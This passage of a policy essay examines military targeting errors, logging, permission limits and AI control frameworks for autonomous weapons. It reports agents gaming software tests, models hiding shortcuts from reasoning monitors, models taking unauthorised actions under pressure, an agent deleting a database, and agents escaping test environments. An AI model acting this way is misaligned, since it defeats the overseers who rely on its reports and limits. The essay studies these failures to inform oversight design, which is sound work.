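An outdated record or a software fault usually affects more than one target. Suppose a campaign strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours at a steady pace, and 20 of them rest on records as misleading as the one for the Minab school. If staff discover the first mistake after six hours, crews have already struck about 250 targets, including about five of the 20. A log showing which record and image each remaining target relied on would let staff find the targets based on old information and recheck them, which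 might save the other 15 or so sites. Without the log, the commander can only halt every strike or carry on. If staff discover the mistake after a day, crews have already struck every target, and the log can't save anyone on that list.

The military had time to use a log this way at Minab, because the first evidence of the mistake reportedly reached it before most of the campaign had taken place. But early news is not enough by itself, since MSF's telephone call during the Kunduz attack did not stop the firing.

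### Finding out what a strike did

The refund shop finds its errors with little effort, because customers who receive too little complain and overpayments show up in the accounts. A wrongful strike may kill everyone who could have complained, and any survivors may have no way to reach the unit that fired.

Aircraft video is a poor substitute for a complaint because it can miss civilian casualties. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an assessment by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon, cites a study of American operations in Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, analysts using air video missed civilian casualties that investigators on the ground later found. That is about 90 percent, although with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent. Investigators presumably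 went where they already suspected harm, so the rate for all strikes may differ.

Cameras can't show who is under a collapsed roof. A 2018 Joint Staff review examined 191 incidents in Iraq and Syria in which the military accepted that civilians had been harmed. Military sources helped identify all but 23, yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the casualties. If both figures cover the same incidents, the 23 that only outsiders reported had, on average, about ten times as many casualties as the rest. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing a few people hit in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at noticing a family under a building.

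Its totals are therefore far lower than those of outside groups:

| Operation | Military count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, Syria, 2017 (killed and wounded) | 240 | 774–1,600 |
| Syria, 2019 (killed) | 21 | 490–1,118 |
| Afghanistan, 2019 (killed) | 108 | 559 |

The outside counts may be wrong too. Some rely heavily on local news and social media, and their compilers can't see the military's strike records. But the gaps are too large to be explained by a few doubtful reports, and Khan and Gopal found a similar gap when they visited strike sites in Iraq.

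Gaps in the log make the undercount worse. When an outside group reports deaths, staff compare the report with records of strikes, and they may close the case if no strike matches. But people type some of those records by hand, and one operator told the RAND team that entries were missing but did not know how many. A missing entry can lead staff to reject a true report. McNerney told Army Times (2022) that his team called the data management "a hot mess". In other cases, staff could not open the network that held the damage assessment, and one official had to fly to another country to retrieve old strike video.

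The military often learned little from even a thorough investigation. McNerney and colleagues found that commanders usually treated each investigation as a separate event, and that the people involved in a strike often never saw the results. Without those results, a crew may not know that it hit the wrong building, and so has no reason to act differently.

### What became of the American programme

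The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm was supposed to fix much of this. Its inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), reported in May that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That same month, senior officials proposed to eliminate or shrink much of the programme. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, the department had not fully met any of the objectives. Defense Secretary Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposal by April 2026, but the Army had stopped paying for a shared incident database that was due to open in October 2025, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the staff had left.

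The inspector general warned that the department might be failing to follow a policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying. The Joint Staff disputed several findings but, according to the inspector general, offered no new evidence.

On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the top US commander in the war in Iran said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped to corroborate them. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, The Intercept (2026) reported in July, and the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Such a tool could help by searching local news for reports of deaths, but if it only compares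 those reports with an incomplete strike log, it will reject true reports faster.

### How aviation learned from fatal errors

Civil aviation shows that records of fatal crashes can help prevent later ones. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT calculated that airline passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and simulators account for part of that roughly fortyfold improvement, but crash investigators' findings prompted many of the changes.

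Flight recorders record the aircraft's movements and the crew's conversation, and are built to survive a crash. Independent investigators, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, study the recordings and the wreckage and publish what they find. Under international rules, the sole purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, and US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

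A third part of the system collects mistakes that killed nobody. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots need not report to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

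Combat and secrecy remove different parts of this system, but neither prevents recording. Drones film their strikes, and targeting software can store every step. In combat, though, an error may go unnoticed. An airline knows how many people were on a missing aircraft, but an air force may not know that anyone was in a building it struck. Fighting also keeps investigators away from the site, at least until it ends.

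Aid groups and journalists can interview witnesses, but they can't see the strike log because it is secret. The military has the log but seldom interviews witnesses, so neither side usually has both kinds of evidence, as crash investigators do. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the military fixed what caused the harm.

Protected reporting could survive both, because officers with security clearances can run a confidential system on a classified network. The US Air Force does something similar when its aircraft crash. It holds a safety investigation that can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate one whose findings can support disciplinary action. McNerney and colleagues found that investigations of civilian deaths, by contrast, carry a stigma of wrongdoing. Pilots also have an incentive to report hazards because the next crash could kill them, and drone operators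 lack that incentive.

### What a model's written reasoning shows

Unlike older targeting software, an AI agent can leave a record of its reasoning, because many models write it out before they act and a company can store the text. In OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60 percent of one kind of cheating, in which the agent ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

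But a model's written reasoning may omit what determined its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

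Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. If the signs are a fair measure, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126, and the number the model did not mention grew from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty led it to mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post that quotes the result, adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

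So if a targeting agent writes that it is ignoring a playground in the image, investigators have good evidence of a fault, but if it writes only that the building matches a known naval store, they have little evidence that it considered anything else. People's accounts have the same weakness, as with the pilots who remembered signals that had never appeared. A log of the records and images the agent opened is more reliable than the agent's own account, because separate software can record them whatever the agent writes.

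### Records that nobody deciding can see

A record prevents an error only if it changes a decision. The 2019 note about the Minab school never reached commanders, so it lowered neither the error rate nor the miss rate. It may even have done some harm if the analyst reasonably assumed that recording the change would lead someone to correct the target list. United's warning was likewise accurate, but the TWA crew never received it.

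More logging would not have solved either problem. A military could test the connections between its systems instead, by entering a harmless correction in one and checking whether it appears on the screen of the officer who approves the target.

An unseen record can still help establish responsibility, because it proves that someone in the organisation knew. Human Rights Watch argues that the Minab investigation should consider what those responsible knew, or should have known, about the school before and during the attack. This matters legally because a serious violation is a war crime if the people behind it acted deliberately or recklessly. A log of which alerts an officer dismissed, and what else was on the screen, would be much better evidence than memory. It should also record who set the time limit and who decided to skip re-verification, so that the blame doesn't fall only on whoever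 pressed "approve".

Human Rights Watch also wants the United States to publish its findings and discipline or prosecute people where appropriate. That conflicts with protected reporting, since few people will voluntarily report a mistake that could end their career. Aviation protects reports of near misses but not of crimes, and that compromise seems the best available.

### A proposed repository

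The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a version of aviation's reporting system for military AI and autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10, would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

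Near misses would probably be the most useful entries in the repository. An officer who rejects a target because it turns out to be a school learns of the error without having to visit a combat site. If review catches 83 of every 100 wrong targets, the repository could record 83 errors that killed no one. Those records would be less useful for understanding the other 17, which may be harder to recognise. Learning about those would require reports from survivors, journalists and aid groups as well as from the military's own staff.

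The proposal is not yet law, and Liang describes the Senate provisions' path through Congress as uncertain. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate text was still the committee's version.

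## Can permission limits stop a wrongful strike?

A permission limit applies before the action, so it can prevent the first mistake even if nobody is paying attention, while a log can at best prevent the next one. The refund shop's payment tool blocks any payment above $200, whatever the agent has concluded about the customer. Limits on weapons can be just as dependable, but only if a machine can check them as easily as it compares two sums of money.

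### Limits that need no judgment

A weapon's computer can check an aim point against a boundary on a map, the time against a deadline, and the loaded munition against a list of permitted ones, all without recognising what it is aiming at. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) relies partly on such limits. It requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get an operator's input.

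A limit of this kind might have saved the hospital in Kunduz. If the gun had been blocked from firing within 150 metres of any site on the no-strike list, the crew would have had to request an exception, and someone would have had to look up which site was in the way. A computer could have checked the hospital's coordinates against the list instantly, but it would have needed the list, which this crew did not have.

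Each limit still depends on something that people have to get right:

| Limit | What the machine checks | What people must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the aim point is inside a boundary | Where to draw the boundary |
| Time | Whether the approval has expired | How quickly the scene can change |
| Weapon type | Whether the munition is on the permitted list | What the munition does to nearby buildings |
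| No-strike list | How far the aim point is from listed sites | Whether the list is complete |
| Second key | Whether two valid codes have arrived | Whether the two people have separate grounds for agreeing |
| "Military objectives only" | Whether the target carries a military label | Whether the label is true |

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) pointed out that certain weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, meaning they attack only targets that an operator has selected. A hard-pressed unit could drop that limit overnight without modifying the weapon.

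The American rules are also changing. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to intervene in or end a system's actions, and that a fail-safe let them take manual control. No treaty sets comparable limits. A conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without opening treaty negotiations, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

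### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest permission limits ever built. Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found allied aircraft on the runway carrying usable nuclear bombs, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Engineers then developed the permissive action link (PAL), a lock built into the weapon that keeps it unusable until someone enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and it then has to be rebuilt at the factory.

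The two-person rule works alongside these locks by requiring two people to act together. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes the authority to use a nuclear weapon, which usually rests with a head of government or someone near that level, from the physical ability to use it, which rests with the crew. The rule divides only the physical ability. When an order arrives, two officers confirm that it is genuine and carry it out, without being asked to judge whether it is wise.

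A second key would not have stopped the missiles that hit the Minab school, because the order was presumably genuine and two officers would have confirmed it. Locks and keys prevent unauthorised strikes, but the strikes at Minab, Kunduz and Kabul were authorised and hit the wrong target.

A less famous part of the weapon is closer to what a targeting system needs. Modern American warheads contain two switches called strong links, which isolate the detonation system from electrical power. One closes only after an operator enters a specific code, and the other only after sensors detect the motion of a real flight. Engineers could show that a single link would fail in an accident less than once in 1,000 times. The requirement was one in a million, so they used two independent links. Multiplying the two failure rates is easier to justify here than with two reviewers who read the same folder,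 because a person's intention and a missile's acceleration are different facts. But it still assumes that the same accident won't make both links fail. In 1961, before this design existed, a bomber crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the plane's bombs.

For a conventional strike, the equivalent would be to require both an officer's approval and a fresh reading from a source the officer doesn't control, such as a check of the aim point against a public map, before releasing the weapon.

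Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders it and never works otherwise. A lock that helps with "never" can interfere with "always", a conflict they call the always/never dilemma. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) shows that US Strategic Command quantifies part of the "always" requirement as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. An extra code can lower that probability if it arrives late or garbled.

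The armed forces therefore resisted PALs and were slow to install them. They eventually accepted them, partly because locked weapons were safer to disperse, and dispersed weapons were harder for an enemy to destroy or capture together. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the code for the land-based missiles was eight zeros for years, though the Air Force has denied it. The Navy left PALs off weapons at sea because a submerged submarine may not be able to receive a code. It relied instead on several keys and procedures that involved most of the crew.

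Nuclear forces can accept these drawbacks because they expect never to fire. A campaign that strikes 1,000 targets in a day would need 1,000 separate authorisations, and the people issuing them would soon have the same reasons to hurry as any other reviewer.

### When a limit depends on a label

Permission limits can only partly enforce the most important rule, which is to strike only military objectives. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish these from civilians and civilian property. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that this principle governs how forces use weapons, so it restricts when, where and under what limits they may use autonomous ones but doesn't support a blanket ban. Software can enforce limits on time and place, but it can't directly check whether a building is a military objective, only whether a database or an image classifier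 has labelled it as one. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that AI may mistake civilians or civilian objects for enemies.

Suppose a list of 1,000 military targets includes 20 civilian buildings mislabeled as military. Software that blocks every target without a military label will let all 20 through, even if it works perfectly and blocks thousands of unlisted buildings. The Minab school had a military label, so this limit would have allowed the strike.

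An area limit might not have helped at Minab either. A planner who used images from 2013, when the school and the naval base shared a compound, would have put the school inside the permitted area. The missile's computer would then have correctly confirmed that the aim point was inside that area.

A limit based on the age of the evidence is more promising, because software can easily read the date when somebody last checked a label, even though it can't tell whether the label is true. The Pentagon's platform reportedly only warned users to re-verify old intelligence. A permission limit would instead block a strike on any fixed target that nobody had checked against new images in, say, the past 30 days. That would have forced someone to check new images of the school before the strike.

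This limit has drawbacks too. Analysts in a hurry could renew the date without checking the target, which would leave a false record that they had. A hard stop can also block an action that somebody urgently needs, as happened in the trial of blocked drug orders. But a naval base will normally still be there after an analyst has spent half an hour checking it, so a commander could apply the rule to fixed targets and set a different one for moving missile launchers.

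### Harm that builds up from permitted steps

Most permission limits apply to one action at a time. A $200 cap on each refund allows a hundred wrong refunds of $40, and a series of military actions can likewise together do harm that no single approval covered.

Imagine an agent that may move drones, point cameras, update its assessments and rank targets without approval. It sends a drone low over a truck. The frightened driver speeds up and turns off the road. The agent records evasive behaviour, raises its assessment of the threat, moves the truck to the top of the list and keeps an armed drone nearby. An officer then sees a top-ranked target that is fleeing, with a weapon in range and little time left. An officer who saw only the strike request could not tell that the driver was running from the drone. The agent had permission for every step and the officer makes the final decision, but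 the agent's own actions produced much of the evidence.

Harm can also build up across strikes that officers approve individually. Suppose a strike needs higher approval only if staff expect it to kill more than ten civilians. A commander could order 50 strikes on the same town, each expected to kill four civilians, without higher approval. The expected total would be 200 deaths, twenty times the limit for a single strike.

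Opposing systems can create the same problem between them. If each side's software is allowed to respond automatically to the other's movements, a series of permitted responses can escalate faster than people can follow. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* describes this danger and concludes that the commercial model, in which autonomous agents drive the work, is unsuitable for military command.

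A cumulative limit addresses some of this. A computer can add up the expected civilian deaths in one town over a week and require higher approval once the total passes a threshold. But the total includes only the deaths that staff expected. An estimate for a naval building full of sailors doesn't include 120 schoolchildren, so striking a school misidentified as that building would add little or nothing to the total.

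### Oktenli's proposal

Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, tried to turn these concerns into a design in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli argues that American policy requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to guarantee it. If the machine finishes before the person on the loop can react, nobody with authority has made the decision.

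The remedy has three parts. A mechanism outside the AI model should decide whether an action is authorised, preferably with help from hardware that the model can't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system should hold for a limited time and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive. An agent's autonomy should depend on what is at stake, so it could gather more sensor data or reposition by itself but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian sites. At each point the system can act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort.

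There is a strong case for enforcing limits outside the model, because a model can sometimes be argued out of its internal safeguards. In *Can Is Not May*, Celebi (2026) ran 7,427 trials with four language models. Under pressure, models limited only by written instructions took unauthorised actions 18.3 percent of the time. Celebi, who is affiliated with the company Plaw, reports that an external check on every tool call reduces this to zero "by construction". That result follows from the design only if the check covers every route to the action and contains the right rules. But PocketOS's agent broke no technical limit when it deleted the database, and *Who May Command* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes several AI agents' escapes from their test environments in July to apparent configuration and containment errors.

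An external check that relies on the same database as the model will also share that database's errors.

Holding an action and aborting it by default prevents a machine from acting just because nobody said no. It puts a person back in the loop for the most serious actions, but that person may not be able to do much in the time allowed. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, describes a commander who must answer for AI recommendations that he or she can't fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". An officer who spends 90 seconds on each request can answer 40 an hour. If the agents submit 60 an hour, a third will expire, and a commander who keeps losing targets that way will be tempted to shorten the reviews. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that a request to approve a particular strike comes far too late in the process.

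The proposal makes irreversible actions wait for a person, which slows them to human speed, although Oktenli says that slowing autonomy to that speed would give the enemy an advantage. Scouting and moving would still happen at machine speed, while killing would not. That seems a sensible trade for most planned strikes, but it works badly for defence against an incoming missile, where aborting can be fatal. If a weapon can't be recalled, the hold must also come before launch.

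Tying autonomy to the stakes would concentrate scarce attention on the actions that can kill, but the system would first have to identify the stakes correctly. Oktenli's example is a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. To recognize one, the system would have to use the same lists and maps that failed at Minab, so the deadliest errors might get the lightest check. Oktenli would hand the decision to a person when trust in the data falls, but trust in the school's entry apparently never fell far enough to trigger that.

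A simpler version avoids this problem by requiring approval for every weapon release, which a machine can identify without classifying the target. Software could still use information about the target to add checks, but never to waive that approval.

### A budget for irreversible acts

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, goes further and proposes to measure control continuously. Sahoo's Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, published in March, treats control as something that can weaken during a mission and that software can partly restore. One of its tools is an irreversibility budget, which addresses the problem of permitted steps that add up. Each tool call has a score s between 0, for an action that someone can fully undo, and 1, for one that nobody can. The agent keeps a running total:

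spent = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …

Once the agent has spent its budget B, it must pause until a person authorises it to continue. A swarm also has a collective budget, so that many drones can't each spend a little and together do something drastic.

The budget is one of six measures, each running from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control):

| Measure | How the framework calculates it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
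| n₁, interpretation | 1 − average gap between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| n₂, correction | (actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change) ÷ target ratio, up to 1 | 0.6 |
| n₃, agreement | 1 − largest gap in confidence between agent and operator ÷ maximum gap | 0.6 |
| n₄, budget left | 1 − spent ÷ B | 0.3 |
| n₅, contact | 1 − time since last confirmed update ÷ maximum time | 0.5 |
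| n₆, swarm | Share of agents that respond correctly and follow their orders | 0.7 |

The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

control score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. From 0.6 to 0.8, the commander checks in more often and sends small test commands to see whether the agents still obey. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they need explicit approval for anything except holding position and protecting themselves. Below 0.2, they go into a safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces the restrictions, as Oktenli also recommends.

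Using the lowest of the six scores prevents five good scores from hiding a bad one, but it also makes false alarms more common. If each measure wrongly fell below its threshold 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the six would do so about 26 percent of the time. Sahoo recognises that an enemy might lower the scores on purpose to make the drones stand down, and suggests hiding and varying the thresholds.

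### Eight drones over a river

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5, and the swarm has a budget of 25.

| Minute | Event | Lowest stated measure | Budget left (n₄) | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | Correction, 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 23 | False sensor data misleads three drones | Agreement, 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
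| 28 | One drone mostly ignores a correction | Agreement, 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's assessments | Budget, 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45 | The drones complete a routine check-in | Not stated | Not stated | 0.86 |

The scenario shows how the parts would fit together, and in it the commander regains control without cancelling the mission. But Sahoo chose all the numbers, so the scenario is not evidence that real drones would behave this way or that anyone could measure the six quantities reliably in combat.

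The drones in the scenario carry no weapons, but the framework's appendix scores authorising a weapons release at 1. With a budget of 5, an armed drone would have to pause only after five releases. The control score would restrict it earlier, but still too late. Starting from a full budget, one release lowers n₄ to 0.8 and a second lowers it to 0.6, and both values still allow the mission to continue under closer monitoring. The third lowers it to 0.4, which restricts the drone to reversible actions. Eight armed drones could therefore release 16 weapons, two each, before any drone's own budget lowered the score below 0.6.

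A smaller budget would not by itself stop the first fatal act. The rule compares the budget with what the agent has already spent, so even if B were 0.5, a drone that had spent nothing would still be under budget when it proposed its first release. For the budget to block that release, the agent would have to add the proposed action to its total before acting. Sahoo does require agents to show the operator their planned actions and projected spending, so an attentive operator could intervene, but the agent wouldn't pause automatically.

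Changing the order of the sum creates another difficulty. By minute 28, n₄ had fallen to 0.71 because a drone had used 1.45 of its budget of 5 on actions such as repositioning and transmitting data. A commander who wants drones to patrol must give them a budget larger than the amount one weapons release uses. Lethal actions therefore need a separate budget of zero, which means each one requires approval. The cumulative budget is better suited to the smaller steps that lead up to a strike.

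The control score's rise from 0.71 to 0.86 at the end also needs explaining. The score can't be higher than n₄, and n₄ can't rise by itself because the amount spent only ever increases. Somebody would have had to cut the recorded spending from 1.45 to 0.70 or less, or raise the budget from 5 to more than 10. Under the appendix, commanders can replenish a budget, which could account for the rise, but the scenario mentions only a check-in. If a commander did replenish the budget, the score would indicate that control had returned to normal even though nobody had undone anything, and the same could happen after a fatal strike.

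The correction measure, n₂, has a similar inconsistency. At minute 28, the disobedient drone makes 40 percent of the intended change and n₂ is 0.67, which implies a target ratio of 0.6. The figures at minutes 0 and 33 imply a target of 1. With that target at minute 28, n₂ would have been 0.40 and the control score would have been on the edge of the next, stricter level. The swarm measure also stays at 1.0 while one drone in eight is disobeying, although its formula gives 0.875. These are probably slips in an illustration, but in a deployed system the inconsistent correction target would determine what the drones were allowed to do.

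### Who decides what an action costs?

In Sahoo's scheme, developers classify each action, procurement agencies verify the classification, and national regulators set minimum standards for the method. Commanders set the size of the budget for each mission and decide whether to replenish it. They therefore can't set the scores while under fire, but they can enlarge the budget whenever it restricts them. Requiring a more senior officer to approve any replenishment would help, but would cause some delay.

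Developers would also struggle to score an action without knowing what follows from it. Sending a set of coordinates is harmless if an analyst files them, but fatal if a gunship crew fires at them. Waghmare and Sufi found that even ordinary software tools are hard to rate. The scale also leaves little room for severity. Sahoo's classification takes some account of how many people or things an action affects, but no action can score more than 1, so ten small movements at 0.1 each would count as much as a killing.

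The most serious limitation of the control score is that it can stay high when the agent and the operator make the same mistake. The agreement measure compares the agent's confidence with the operator's, so it falls only when they disagree. At Minab, the officers and their software apparently both treated the school as a naval building, so agreement would have been nearly perfect. If the system had also interpreted its orders correctly, followed corrections and stayed in contact, the control score could have been close to 1 at launch.

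Suppose instead that an agent had noticed the playground. Under Sahoo's rules, it would have to report the disagreement and present its evidence, and n₃ would fall. But if the operator trusted the database and overrode the warning, the agent would have to obey unless doing so would break a built-in safety constraint. A constraint against striking any building with an unresolved report of children would let the agent refuse. Someone with authority over the strike would then have to resolve the report, preferably by looking at a new picture.

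## Where should human judgment sit when force is lethal?

American policy doesn't settle who decides whether a report of children near a target is true, or how late in the process that decision comes. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The operators of these exempt systems are "on the loop", meaning they can intervene but don't have to approve each strike.

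In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's text is not that strict. Liang notes that "appropriate levels" has not been clearly defined, so people with incompatible views can all claim to meet the requirement.

### Approval of every strike

Advocates of a legal minimum want a law or treaty that bars weapons from killing unless a person has approved that particular act. Such a rule would stop a hurried commander from waiving human approval or a new defence secretary from quietly dropping the requirement. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the AI provisions in the Senate's defence bill, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS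 that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons but would still like Congress to put the human's central role into law.

The case for mandatory approval doesn't depend on reviewers being very good. An officer who catches half of the wrong targets spares the people at those sites. The rule also means that the weapon doesn't fire if the officer doesn't answer. Other reasons for the rule have little to do with error rates. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) lists responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions, alongside safety, as reasons that scholars and officials give for keeping people involved. Some of them also argue that only people can properly apply the laws of war, because those laws were written with human beings in mind.

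Senator Ruben Gallego adds that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore to go to war. That is true only if approving a strike takes real effort. A hundred approval desks, staffed around the clock and spending ten minutes on each target, could approve 14,400 strikes a day, more than the United States carried out in the first month of the Iran campaign.

The main weakness of a legal minimum is that an officer can sign the required approval without checking the target. Legislators could specify what approval involves, such as a recent image and a source separate from the targeting database. But they would also need an exception for incoming missiles, and it would cover some of the errors the rule is supposed to prevent. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was an incoming missile.

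### Judgment in the design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that last-moment human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. A human check can serve as a final safeguard when errors are visible and people can revisit a decision, but in combat, time is short, information is poor and nobody can reverse the decision.

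Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, much like the warning about a white Corolla in Kabul. Soldiers who see a white van must rely on cues such as its movements, its timing and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that a model can in principle learn those cues if they are systematic enough to guide a soldier. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is acting on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone. He answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that a situation too novel for a system trained on extensive data is unlikely to be easier for one exhausted operator.

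Somebody must also decide how much risk of killing an innocent driver is acceptable to stop a real bomb. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should settle this beforehand, so that every unit applies the same balance. Designers would build that balance into the system. Operators would stop second-guessing individual strikes and watch for signs of systemic failure, such as a drift in what the system attacks.

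The Kabul case supports much of this, because hours of watching didn't correct the mistake. But Santoro rejects the override as a main safeguard only when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". His argument leaves room for a late check that brings in new facts, such as a new photograph of the building. The novelty argument also leaves out the option of not firing. An operator who can't tell what a van is carrying may still recognize that nobody knows, and hold fire for that reason.

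A more basic difficulty is that designers have to rely on records of past strikes, which are often wrong. To teach a model which vans are dangerous, they need to know which earlier vans held explosives. Officials first counted the Kabul strike as a success, and a model trained on that record would learn that loading containers into a white car is a sign of a bomb. Similarly, Epic's first sepsis model failed because it learned from cases that doctors had already recognised.

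Fixing the balance in advance also doesn't help when an outdated record makes a school look like a military site, because a strike on the school then satisfies the rule.

Systemic failures can also take a long time to detect. Suppose 1 percent of a system's strikes hit the wrong target, and a software update raises that to 3 percent. Over the next 100 strikes, operators should expect three mistakes instead of one. But an unchanged system would make three or more about 8 percent of the time, so they couldn't be confident that anything was wrong. After 500 strikes, 15 mistakes instead of five would leave little doubt, but the fault would already have caused ten extra wrongful strikes. This assumes that operators hear about every mistake at once. They could watch for earlier warning signs, such as a rise in the share of targets close to homes, but a single outdated record, like the one at Minab,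 would not show up in any such pattern.

### Judgment displaced before anyone decides

Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is also sceptical of the final approval, but doubts that human judgment at the design stage can replace it. She is concerned about agents built on language models that do "data fusion", combining camera feeds, radar, intercepted messages and informants' reports into one picture. It is unclear how far armed forces have got with this. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the defence company Anduril, has such an agent at its centre. But the Pentagon promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in its January 2026 AI strategy, and its Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prize money for software that lets commanders direct unmanned vehicles in plain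 language.

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks it to work out which. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes. An older system could not have done this unless someone had programmed the search in advance. The same abilities that make the agent useful also move decisions away from people:

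- **Initiative.** The agent decides whether three glimpses of blue are enough, whether to send a drone for a better look and whether to consult a person.
- **Interpretation.** Even if engineers write a rule for when to consult a person, a language model interprets the rule.
- **Pursuit of goals.** The agent breaks the order into smaller tasks and reorders them as events change, so it may gradually pursue something other than what the commander meant.
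- **Memory.** The agent may accept weaker evidence because it remembers that shade once changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle. An officer who sees it treat two similar scenes differently can't tell whether it knows something more or has made a mistake.
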